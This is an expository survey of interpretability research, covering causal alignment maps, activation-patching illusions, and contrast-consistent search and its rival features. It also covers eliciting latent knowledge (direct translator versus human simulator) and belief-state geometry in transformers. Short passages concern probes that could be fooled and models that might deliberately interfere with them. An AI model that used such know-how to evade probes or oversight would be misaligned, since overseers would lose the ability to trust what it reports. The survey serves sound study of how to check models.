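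An alignment map might exist but be impossible to learn from data, so Sutter and colleagues tried training some. Their main language task was the indirect-object task from the circuit tests, in which the model must name the person who receives something. The algorithm's one intermediate value records whether the giver is the first or the second person named. They used four Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only the two largest learned the task. With a nonlinear alignment map, the algorithm matched randomly initialised models of all four sizes with 100% interchange accuracy. The theorem does not cover this result, because a random network fails the fifth assumption. The result is arguably worse for the method than the theorem is, because the method found an algorithm for the task in networks that cannot do the task at all.

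They found a weaker version of the same effect in small networks that judge whether two pairs of vectors have the same relation (both equal or both unequal). On random versions of these networks, the most complex maps scored over 80%. One algorithm, which copies the first vector and then does everything else in a single step, stayed near 50% even with nonlinear maps, probably because the maps were too small.

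Sutter and colleagues measured all these scores on held-out data, but in the language task the test sentences were new only as sentences and used the same names as the training set. When the test sentences used entirely new names, the nonlinear map no longer worked on the random 410-million-parameter model. On the trained model it was still perfect, and a linear map did reasonably well. This harder test of generalisation therefore separated the trained model from the random one, which the standard score could not do.

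### What a limit on the maps achieves

If φ is restricted to rotations, it can't act as a look-up table. A rotation of a 16-dimensional space has 120 adjustable numbers and applies the same rule to every activation. Once training has fixed those numbers, each swap leads to one definite point, and the network's response to that point may contradict the algorithm, which would make the claim false. In the vector task, linear maps lost much of their accuracy in the third layer, while nonlinear maps stayed close to perfect in every layer.

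The best evidence that restricting the maps to linear ones helps comes from networks whose algorithm is known. Sutter and colleagues trained a network to carry out one of two algorithms for the same logical task, then tested it for both. Linear maps gave the correct algorithm a score of 100% and the wrong one about 75%. For a network trained on the other algorithm, the scores were 100% and about 65%. With nonlinear maps, the differences almost disappeared. However, the training had forced each intermediate value into its own set of neurons, an arrangement that linear maps can easily find. The experiment therefore shows that linear maps can tell algorithms apart when a network stores its values linearly, but not that networks usually store them that way.

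The justification for the limit therefore has to come from outside the test. Many researchers accept the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces (lines, planes and their higher-dimensional equivalents). Critics reply that networks compute nonlinear functions, so there is no reason to expect this in advance. Other studies have also found recurrent networks that store sequences nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case. They noticed that linear maps improved during training at about the same time as the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, whereas the most complex nonlinear map was nearly perfect throughout. This inclined them towards the linear hypothesis for that task, although they could not support the intuition with an argument.

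### An effect that neither input produces

Linear maps can mislead as well. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes how copying a single direction from one run to another can change a model's answer through a pathway the model was not using.

Suppose a component has two activations. The first differs between inputs A and B but has no effect on anything later in the network. The second would change the answer if it moved, but it is 0 on both inputs. Let A produce (1, 0) and B produce (−1, 0). Copying both activations from A into B gives (1, 0), and the answer does not change. Now copy only the part along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The rule is

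patched activation = *b* + ((*a* − *b*) · *v*) *v*,

where *a* and *b* are the activations on A and B. The result is (0, 1). The second activation is now 1, which neither input produces, and the answer changes. A researcher who had trained *v* to change the answer would conclude that she had found where the model stores the difference between A and B.

Makelov and colleagues found such directions in a language model on the indirect-object task, in a layer that earlier work had judged to contribute almost nothing. They also found a direction that further experiments supported as the real one, so they did not reject the method altogether. Wu and colleagues replied in 2024, arguing in part, according to Méloux and colleagues, that the directions still predict and control the model's behaviour, which may be all an explanation is for. Sutter and colleagues report a further argument, that the illusions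 may come from particular ways of evaluating the method and depend on how one defines causality.

A more recent paper, *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026), makes the problem easier to detect. It proves that when a researcher splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of copying each part approximately add up to the effect of copying the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an opposing effect. In the example above, copying the diagonal direction raises the second activation by 1, copying the perpendicular direction lowers it by 1, and copying everything leaves it at 0.

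Excesses of this kind are common. In one small language model judging film reviews, intervening on a single learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess across fourteen models by changing only the training objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input instead of rewarding a larger effect. Copying the whole activation involves no learning, so researchers can use it as a baseline for checking any learned direction.

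### Stating the assumptions

Two position papers from 2026 propose changes to how researchers report such claims. Lin and Liu, in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, borrow a norm from econometrics, where a paper that claims a cause is expected to state the assumptions that its evidence depends on. They want interpretability papers to:

- state in the abstract whether the claim is causal;
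- name the strategy for identifying the cause;
- list the assumptions behind it;
- test at least one of them;
- explain how the conclusion would change if they failed.

The assumptions behind activation patching include that the chosen components account for every causal pathway and that patching does not activate a dormant pathway. The illusion that Makelov and colleagues described occurs when the second assumption fails.

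Lin and Liu examined ten well-known papers and found none with a section on identification assumptions. Six partially discussed those assumptions, and none tested whether its causal claim could be false. Five treated a good score, such as a circuit's accuracy in reproducing the model, as if it established the cause. Lin and Liu selected the ten deliberately and only one person rated them, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. They also report that none of the 30 papers in a larger audit had such a section, but that figure is almost useless because the raters worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, which wouldn't be expected to contain one.

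*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* concentrates on matching each claim to the kind of evidence it needs. It uses a three-level ladder devised by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and illustrates it with a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Level | Question | What a positive answer supports |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations go along with refusal? | A probe can read refusal from this layer. |
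| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often the model refuses? | Changing this layer alters refusal under the conditions tested. |
| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the model complied, which change would have made it refuse? | This change would have caused a refusal on this run. |

Evidence at one level does not support a claim at the next. The paper describes counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for networks in one respect, because we can rerun a network on the same prompt with a specified change to its activations, whereas we cannot both give a patient a drug and withhold it on the same occasion. However, the rerun gives us no reason to expect the same result on other prompts.

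Neither proposal makes an explanation unique. In the hand-built XOR network, a researcher who followed both would report that *h*₁ and *h*₂ behave as the two-case formula requires under all interchanges, and that she had not tested the second layer. This claim would be true, but narrower than "the network uses the two-case formula". Méloux and colleagues suggest also requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, or to justify each omission by its lack of causal effect. In the hand-built network, this requirement would resolve the ambiguity, since a full account includes both formulas in sequence. They do not think preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because several explanations in their experiments were equally simple.

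### If the predictions hold

Méloux and colleagues also consider the pragmatic answer that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control what the network does. They treat whether it must also be the true explanation as a philosophical question whose answer depends on the reader's purposes. The pragmatic answer is clearly right for some purposes. For example, the two-case formula always correctly predicts what the hand-built network will do when *h*₁ changes.

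Two explanations can agree on every prediction tested so far and differ on the next one. Suppose someone fixes *g*₂ at 1. The not-both formula correctly predicts that the network will answer 1 on (1, 1). The two-case formula as located in the first layer makes no prediction, because it does not include *g*₂. A pragmatist therefore has to specify which inputs and interventions the predictions should cover, then test the predictions on them. The nonlinear maps for random networks would have met a pragmatic standard limited to new sentences but failed one that included new names.

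## Searching for a model's beliefs by their logical relations

A researcher who probes for sentiment can score the probe against labelled reviews. No such labels exist for what a language model believes. People can mark statements as true or false, but a probe trained on those marks learns what the markers think, and the model may have learned something they don't know. Whether language models have beliefs at all is disputed. Here a belief means an internal record of whether a statement is true, which might be right even when the model's output is wrong. (Statisticians use "belief state" for something different, covered in the next section.)

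Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, proposed searching for such a record without labels. They reasoned that truth obeys the rules of logic and that few other features in a model would. If so, the search could use a formal relation as its only criterion.

### Contrast-consistent search

Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), has four steps:

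1. Turn each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run the model on both and record the activations at the last token.
3. Subtract the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and do the same for "No". Otherwise the most obvious difference within a pair would be its last word.
4. Train a linear probe that turns each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the statement is true.

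Write *p*⁺ for the probe's output on the "Yes" statement and *p*⁻ for its output on the "No" statement. Training minimises the average over all questions of

*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe that always output 0.5 would also have zero consistency loss, so the second term, the confidence loss, penalises uncertain outputs. Outputs of 0.5 and 0.5 give a loss of 0 + 0.25, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.01 + 0.04, and outputs of 1 and 0 give zero. To answer a question, the probe averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻ and answers "yes" if the result is above 0.5.

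Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, which included film reviews, news topics and common-sense questions. They left one model out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the datasets. Averaged over the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly and rebalancing their answers between the two options gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct labels gave 83.7%. The CCS loss does not determine which end of the scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues used the labels to score both readings on each test set and kept the better score.

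Burns and colleagues got their most suggestive result when they put a list of absurd answers before the question. One model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9% correct, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggests that the probe detected information that the output no longer reflected. But a list of correct answers had a similar effect on the models, so the absurd list may have confused the model rather than led it to imitate falsehoods.

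In the same paper, Burns and colleagues also took the difference between the two activations in each pair and classified questions by the direction along which these differences varied most. This method scored 70.1% without using probabilities or negation, which is a reason for caution about how much the logical relation contributes.

### Every yes-or-no feature has zero loss

A year later, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the relation does not pick out belief. Let *h* be any feature of a question that is either 0 or 1. Set *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*. Then

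- the consistency loss is [*h* − (1 − (1 − *h*))]² = (*h* − *h*)² = 0;
- the confidence loss is min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0, because one of the two numbers is always 0.

The loss cannot go below zero, so this probe is optimal, and its answer to every question is simply *h*. Suppose *h* is 1 when a question mentions cats:

| Question | Correct answer | *p*⁺ = *h* | *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* | Loss | Probe's answer |
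|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Are cats reptiles? | No | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is Paris in France? | Yes | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Is Paris in Spain? | No | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |

The cat detector has a perfect loss even though it gets only two of the four questions right. All 16 ways of answering the four questions have a perfect loss, because the relation connects the two statements in each pair but doesn't connect one question to another. Answers chosen by tossing a coin would therefore also have a perfect loss.

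One of the 16 candidates answers "yes" to everything. This is the feature "the statement ends in Yes". Burns and colleagues anticipated this one, so CCS subtracts the averages to remove it, but that step doesn't remove the other false candidates.

Farquhar and colleagues also proved a version for probes that are not fully certain. It uses a corrected confidence loss, min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻, 1 − *p*⁺, 1 − *p*⁻)², which treats outputs near 0 and near 1 alike. For any probe and any set of questions, replacing *p* with 1 − *p* in both statements reverses the answers without changing the loss. For example, outputs of 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8, which changes the answer from "yes" to "no", and the loss is 0.02 both times.

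The proofs show that these probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. With fewer statements than dimensions, a linear probe can come close to almost any of them, for the same reason that one could fit arbitrary labels on 300 sentences. With more data, a linear probe can approximate fewer of them, and which one training finds depends on which features are easy to find in the activations. Truth might be the easiest feature to find, but the loss does not guarantee that.

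### Planted words and planted opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. They ran the method on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, with 50 random starting points for the probe. Accuracy on the reviews' sentiment fell to chance (50%), while many of the probes could tell "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy.

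Real datasets don't have words like "banana" and "shed" inserted at random, so a second experiment inserted an opinion instead. Each prompt introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews, and stated at random that she thought the review was positive or negative. CCS then predicted Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. In a third experiment, the prompt described Alice as an anti-capitalist who gives the wrong topic whenever a text is about a company, but it didn't state her opinion on the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer for companies while doing well on other topics. Two simpler unsupervised methods mostly gave the right answer for companies.

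Probes trained with labels worked well throughout, so the correct answers were still readable from the activations. The planted words had less effect on a version of the T5 model trained to follow instructions, and Alice's opinion dominated the results only after she had repeated it several times. Farquhar and colleagues also can't be sure the probes tracked her opinion, because a feature that registers whether the word "positive" or "negative" appears twice in the prompt would give the same results.

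Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why CCS finds prominent features. They trained probes on Meta's Llama 2 using one term of the loss at a time. On five datasets where full CCS scored 87–100%, the confidence term alone scored 81–100%. The consistency term, which expresses the logical relation meant to identify truth, scored only 60–70% on its own.

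The consistency term is weak because it is easy to satisfy by accident. If the activations hardly vary along the probe's direction, every statement gets a probability near 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair sum to about one. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with high variance, which often include the intended feature when the pairs are well made.

Schouten and Bloem therefore replaced the loss with a relative measure. If *s*⁺ and *s*⁻ are the positions of the two statements along a direction, they look for the direction that minimises the sum over all pairs of

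(*s*⁺ + *s*⁻)² − (*s*⁺)² − (*s*⁻)² = 2*s*⁺*s*⁻.

This is most negative when the two statements lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. Standard linear algebra gives the exact answer, so the result does not depend on a random start, and it also ranks all the other directions. On most datasets, accuracy was about the same as with CCS.

The ranking also shows when a dataset has failed to isolate one feature. On COPA, a test of common-sense reasoning about causes and effects, the top direction predicted the correct answer no better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem read its most extreme examples and identified it as sentiment, because it separated pleasant answers ("His guests were gracious") from unpleasant ones ("His guests went hungry"). The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, slightly better than the best of 30 CCS runs, but they needed labels, not just examples,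 to establish that it followed truth.

### A longer list of relations

Truth satisfies other relations besides negation, so a natural repair is to add more of them. In a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, written for a group of six, Kaarel Hänni generalised CCS in this way. The procedure is to list the concepts of interest, write down how they relate, turn each relation into a loss term, and search the model for features that make the total loss small.

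Hänni compares this to Ramsification, a technique from the philosophy of science for theories whose terms have no independent definition. Given "Electrons have charge" and "Electrons cause lightning", we let "electron" and "charge" refer to whatever makes the sentences as true as possible. A contrived meaning could fit perfectly, so Hänni suggests considering only features that a network has learned, since these are more likely to be natural concepts.

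For truth, the list would include the rules for "and" and "or". When all values are 0 or 1, "A and B" should get the smaller of A's and B's values, and "A or B" should get the larger. Let A be "Cats are mammals" and B be "Paris is in Spain". The five candidates in the rows below also give each statement's negation the opposite value, so they all have zero loss under CCS.

| Candidate | A | B | A and B | A or B | Satisfies the new rules? |
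|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Truth with the ends swapped | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | No |
| Mentions cats | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No |
| Beliefs of someone who thinks Paris is in Spain | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Beliefs of someone who is wrong about both | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

The extra relations rule out the cat detector, because "A and B" mentions cats but should get a 0. They would soon rule out randomly planted words too, since a word chosen by coin toss for "A and B" will match the required value only by luck. They also settle which end of the scale means "true", a use of conjunctions that Burns and colleagues had suggested in an appendix.

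Logical relations cannot rule out the beliefs of a person who is mistaken but reasons correctly. Negation alone allows all 16 assignments of true and false to the statements A, B, "A and B" and "A or B". The rules for "and" and "or" leave four, one for each way of assigning values to A and B. With ten logically independent statements, 1,024 assignments remain, however many compounds we build from them. Further rules of inference don't reduce that number, because every possible world satisfies them all. Hänni notes the converse, that any assignment of 0s and 1s that meets the conditions for coherence describes some possible world.

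Known facts can rule out assignments that logic allows. Requiring A to be 1 leaves two of the four assignments, and also requiring B to be 0 leaves only the true one, but these requirements are labels. Hänni describes the original method as looking for truth in the sense of the coherence theory, on which beliefs are true when they fit together, and compares added labels to constraints from the correspondence theory, on which beliefs are true when they fit the world.

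The same difficulty arises for other concepts on Hänni's list. A search for a model's preferences could use the axioms of expected utility, but ranking gambles by the expected value of any quantity would satisfy those axioms. The post presents a framework and suggests experiments, and says the group had not yet run the new ones.

A defender of the approach can reply that most of the 1,024 assignments won't correspond to any feature in the model. Burns argued in a companion post that only a few features would behave like truth, so researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own beliefs. Farquhar and colleagues disagree, arguing that a model trained to predict internet text would benefit from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and that each of these sets of beliefs would be roughly coherent. Neither side has counted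 such features, but the experiments with Alice make it hard to assume there are only a few.

The most troublesome candidate is the set of beliefs held by the people checking the model. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes the standard version of the problem, which Christiano and colleagues posed in 2021. A "direct translator" reports what the model represents, while a "human simulator" reports what a human judge would conclude from the available evidence. Both can be coherent, and they give the same answer wherever the judge is right, so labels on questions that people can check won't separate them. They differ on the questions that people get wrong, but there a training objective can't depend directly on facts that the developers can't observe, as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out.

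### Truth probes in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since obtained better answers without labelled data by requiring more than logical consistency. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) introduced internal coherence maximisation, which searches for true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. It scored 77.0% on school mathematics problems, where CCS scored 67.0%. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 90.9% and CCS scored 63.0%. The TruthfulQA result is encouraging because common misconceptions can be consistent with one another, so logic alone cannot exclude them, and the method mostly avoided them on this benchmark.

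Success on a benchmark doesn't guarantee that the method will avoid other rival features. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS and several alternatives on data with competing features, mostly using Llama 3.1. They did not test internal coherence maximisation, but they included a prompting method that needs less compute and produces labels of similar accuracy. When a character in the prompt agreed with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points. Most lost less than 5 points when the competing feature was extra punctuation, and less than 2 when it was a change of tense. We would expect this pattern if the methods follow whichever feature is most prominent.

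A test with political statements was more realistic because the competing feature, political leaning, was already in the data. The prompts asked whether each statement was factually correct. Every method except some combinations of many probes gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. Most methods were also about as confident on political value judgements, which have no agreed answer, as on mathematics.

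A small amount of supervision sometimes worked better than any logical relation. Canavan and colleagues trained a probe on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell safe computer commands from malicious ones. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama, the probe ranked a safe command sequence above a malicious one 87% of the time. No other method exceeded 75% when at least 99% of the training examples were safe. With the 8-billion-parameter model, the same kind of probe reached 67%, and it too followed political leaning on the political statements. No method was reliable across all the tests.

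CCS remains useful for finding features that differ within pairs of statements, but its loss doesn't justify calling such a feature a belief. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* cites the original result as evidence that models often contain relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. This claim is about what information is present, and the accuracy of the supervised probes supports it well. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) goes further and treats the output of a CCS probe as the model's internal estimate of whether a statement is true. That interpretation would need separate evidence that the probe isn't detecting sentiment, politics or somebody else's opinion.

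Such evidence is hardest to get where the method would be most valuable, which is when people can't tell which answers are right. A probe that tracks the wrong feature will then look the same as one that works, and Canavan and colleagues warn that the failure could go unnoticed until it causes serious harm. Their tests did not cover richer consistency relations of the kind Hänni proposed, or models that deliberately interfere with the probe.

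## A geometry predicted from the source of the training data

Logical consistency could not single out a model's beliefs, because too many other features follow the same rules. Researchers can derive a much more specific relation when they generate the training data themselves. Because they know the process that produces every token, they can calculate what an ideal predictor would keep track of after any sequence and how those quantities would be arranged geometrically. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) made this calculation for small transformers and then looked for the predicted geometry in the trained networks' activations. They used computational mechanics, a theory that grew out of research on the limits of prediction in chaotic systems.

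### A process with hidden states

A hidden Markov model generates tokens by moving among a fixed set of states. The probability of each move, and of the token that comes with it, depends only on the current state. An observer sees the tokens but not the states.

The main example is a process called Mess3, which has three states and three tokens, A, B and C. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability *x* = 0.05. The state it arrives in then emits its own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability *α* = 0.85, and each of the other letters with probability 0.075. We can collect these numbers in one matrix per token. In the matrix *T*(A), each entry is the probability of moving from the row's state to the column's state and emitting an A:

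| | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **From state 1** | 0.765 | 0.00375 | 0.00375 |
| **From state 2** | 0.0425 | 0.0675 | 0.00375 |
| **From state 3** | 0.0425 | 0.00375 | 0.0675 |

The top left entry, for example, is 0.9 × 0.85.

### Updating a belief

An observer who sees an A can't be sure that the process is in state 1, because the other two states also sometimes emit an A. She can only give each state a probability. These three probabilities are her belief state, which is different from a belief about whether a statement is true.

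An ideal predictor needs all three numbers. The hidden state fixes the probabilities of everything that follows, so the belief state gives the probability of any future sequence. A predictor that treats two pasts as the same when they imply different probabilities for what follows will eventually make worse forecasts than it could have.

Each new token *z* changes the belief state *η* to

*η*′ = *η* *T*(*z*) / (*η* *T*(*z*) **1**),

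where *η* is a row of probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. The denominator adds up the entries of the numerator, so that the new probabilities sum to one. It is also the probability of seeing *z*.

Suppose the observer starts with no information, so *η* = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and sees an A. The columns of *T*(A) sum to 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. A third of each gives (0.2833, 0.025, 0.025), which adds up to ⅓, and dividing by ⅓ gives (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). A second token updates this again:

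| Tokens seen | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| A, then A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| A, then B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 |
| B, then A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 |

The last two rows differ because the process may have moved since the first token, so the more recent one counts for more.

Since the three probabilities sum to one, we can plot each belief state as a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Seeing an A moves every point into a smaller, distorted triangle near the state 1 corner. B and C do the same near the other two corners. After one token the belief must lie in one of three small triangles, after two tokens in one of nine still smaller ones, and after ten in one of 59,049. Plotting all the beliefs gives a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales. The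 three matrices completely determine this fractal, so anyone who has them can draw it before training a network.

### The fractal in the trained network

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer, with 64 activations per token in each layer, to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. The network never received the hidden states or the beliefs. After training, they ran it on every possible sequence of up to ten tokens and calculated the correct belief for each. They then fitted a linear map from the final layer's activations *a* to the beliefs *b*,

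*b* ≈ *Wa* + *c*,

choosing *W* and *c* to minimise the squared error. When they plotted the mapped activations, the fractal appeared. The mean squared error was about 0.0004, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.02 in a probability.

The researchers knew the fractal before they fitted the map and had 64 dimensions to choose from, so the match might have come from the fitting alone. To check this, they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences and fitted the map again. The target was still the same fractal, but each sequence now had the wrong point on it, and the map sent almost everything to the centre of the triangle. This is expected, because 65 adjustable numbers for each coordinate are too few to match 88,572 sequences to arbitrary points.

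Shai and colleagues also fitted the map on a random 20% of the sequences and tested it on the other 80%, where the error was similar. This is a fairly easy test, because most of the held-out sequences differ from some training sequence only in their earliest tokens, which hardly affect the belief. Checkpoints saved during training are more informative. The fractal emerged gradually, and checkpoints that predicted tokens better also had more accurate maps. The fractal is therefore not simply a product of the network's architecture or starting weights.

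None of these controls excludes a duller explanation. In Mess3, the probability that the next token is A is

*P*(A) = 0.114 + 0.659 × (the belief in state 1),

and the same formula holds for B and C with their own states. We can therefore recover the whole belief from the next-token forecast with a linear formula. The network was trained to produce that forecast, so a good fit may mean only that its activations contain the forecast.

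### When different beliefs give the same forecast

The second process in the paper separates beliefs from forecasts. The Random-Random-XOR process repeats a cycle of three tokens, each 0 or 1. The first two are coin tosses and the third is their XOR. Suppose that an observer has worked out where in the cycle the process is:

| What the observer knows | Chance that the next token is 1 | If it is 1, the token after that |
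|---|---|---|
| A new cycle is starting | 50% | 0 or 1, with equal probability |
| The first token was 0 | 50% | 1 |
| The first token was 1 | 50% | 0 |

The three beliefs give the same forecast for the next token but different forecasts for the token after it. Activations that held only the next-token forecast could not distinguish the beliefs, so a layout that separates them is much stronger evidence for the theory.

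The process has five hidden states and 36 possible beliefs, which form a pattern in four dimensions. Shai and colleagues found this pattern when they joined the activations from all the layers, but not in the final layer or any other single layer. Distances between the beliefs in the network closely followed the distances in the predicted pattern (*R*² = 0.95), and followed the differences between next-token forecasts much less closely (*R*² = 0.31). *R*² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for.

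The missing pattern in the final layer is consistent with the theory, because the output needs only the next-token forecast, and distinctions present in earlier layers can disappear before that point. But the theory doesn't specify which layers should hold the pattern, so finding it in any one layer or in all of them together would have counted as a success. Joining the layers also gives the map at least 256 activations with which to fit at most 2,046 binary sequences of up to ten tokens, many of which this process can't produce. The paper's shuffling and held-out tests were for Mess3, so this more important result has less protection against overfitting.

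The prediction could still have failed. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer, with weights Rick Goldstein chose by hand, that solves the Random-Random-XOR task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly in its activations. Solving the task therefore doesn't guarantee a linear layout, so it is informative that training produced one.

Shai and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they could not say whether the network used the beliefs or carried out anything like the update formula. They also point out that infinitely many hidden Markov models can generate the same token sequences. They expect networks to represent beliefs over the states of a minimal one, because this corresponds to a standard way of describing the possible futures. But fitting a linear map cannot distinguish beliefs over these three states from any other description that is a linear transformation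 of them.

### How attention approximates the update

The update formula works in sequence, with each belief calculated from the one before. A transformer's attention works in parallel, adding up weighted contributions from all the tokens so far. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what the update becomes under this restriction. For a hidden state *S*, the approximation is

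*P*(*S*) + the sum, over all tokens *z* so far, of [*P*(*S* | *z*) − *P*(*S*)].

It starts from the long-run probability of each state and adds the correction that each token would produce on its own. In Mess3, a token's correction is multiplied by 1 − 3*x* for every step since the token appeared. At *x* = 0.15, it falls to 55% of its original size after one step, 30% after two and 17% after three.

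This leads to detailed predictions about a one-layer transformer. The attention weights should shrink by the same factor whatever the tokens are. The vectors that attention adds for a given letter should all point in the same direction. Activations straight after attention should form an intermediate fractal, which the rest of the layer should then warp into the belief fractal. Piotrowski and colleagues found all of this in trained networks, except that the first two positions' input vectors had the wrong length and the intermediate fractal matched closely only when *α* was between 0.2 and 0.6.

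They also avoided most of the problem of fitting a map to a known answer. They plotted the activations along the directions of greatest variation, which can be found without using the predicted beliefs. However, they sometimes rotated the plots slightly to line them up with the theory.

According to the paper, the researchers noticed how the attention weights decayed, saw the resemblance to 1 − 3*x*, and then derived the exact form, so the decay is partly a post hoc description. A better test comes from processes in which *x* is above ⅓, where 1 − 3*x* is negative and a token's correction should therefore switch sign at every step. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single attention head can't produce this pattern, but two heads with opposite outputs can. Transformers with one head predicted worse and had an incomplete belief geometry. With a second head, the predicted pattern appeared.

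### Data with several parts

Most interesting data needs far more than three hidden states. If a process has *N* independent parts with three states each, a belief about the whole needs 3*ᴺ* − 1 dimensions, which soon exceeds the number of activations in any network as *N* grows. A separate belief about each part needs only 2*N* dimensions in total. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested these two possibilities against each other.

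The researchers ran five small processes in parallel and combined their outputs at each step into one of 432 tokens. The network received no direct information that the tokens had parts. A joint belief about all five processes would vary in 242 dimensions, while five separate beliefs would vary in 10 altogether. Real activations never lie exactly in a lower-dimensional subspace, so the researchers counted the dimensions needed to hold 95% of the variance. By this measure, the joint belief would need 135 dimensions and the separate beliefs 10. The network's count fell from about 100 to 11 during training, and the five parts ended up in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The network described in the main text had only 120 activations per token, too few to represent the joint belief, but larger networks with 480 gave similar results.

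This experiment specifies a rival hypothesis in advance and predicts a number of dimensions under each hypothesis, which few interpretability studies do. But the low number could also result from how a transformer's output layer works. When the parts are independent, the probability of a token is a product of five probabilities. The output layer works with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum, so the output needs only about a dozen dimensions, whatever the rest of the network does. The paper also acknowledges that in these processes the belief about each part corresponds exactly to the forecast for that part, so the experiment compares separate and joint layouts but can't distinguish beliefs from forecasts.

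An experiment with noisy data partly addresses this doubt. The researchers replaced a fraction of the tokens with random ones. This noise makes the beliefs about different parts depend on one another, so keeping those beliefs separate loses information. The networks still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With a lot of noise, they later expanded into more dimensions and predicted better.

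*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to parts that influence each other. The data come from two simulated agents that take turns, each receiving the other's output as input. The paper proves that an ideal observer can still keep a separate belief about each agent. If both agents have three hidden states and one of them has three possible actions, the separate beliefs take 10 dimensions and a joint belief takes 26. Linear maps recovered both sets of beliefs from a trained transformer almost perfectly (*R*² of at least 0.992).

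Ehrlich and colleagues also carried out the intervention missing from the 2024 paper. They replaced the part of the activations that held the belief about one agent with the belief that a different sequence would have produced, then compared the network's new forecast with the correct forecast for the altered belief. The replacement closed about 98% of the gap between the original forecast and the correct one. The beliefs therefore affect the network's output, at least in that process, although they could not steer the network's forecasts in every process they tried.

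Ehrlich and colleagues prove in another theorem that any pair of linked sequences can be described as the output of two agents in a loop. Finding two separate beliefs in a network is therefore not, by itself, evidence that two agents produced its data. They also show that the advantage of separate beliefs can disappear if the observer sees only a simplified version of the agents' behaviour.

### When nobody knows the source

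All these predictions start from transition matrices, and nobody has the matrices for English. Shai and colleagues noted in 2024 that a hidden Markov model can represent any collection of token sequences if it may have infinitely many states. So some such model exists for English, but we can't derive predictions from it until someone specifies it. Even then, the beliefs would have too many dimensions to fit in the activations without some form of compression, and the theory does not yet determine which form.

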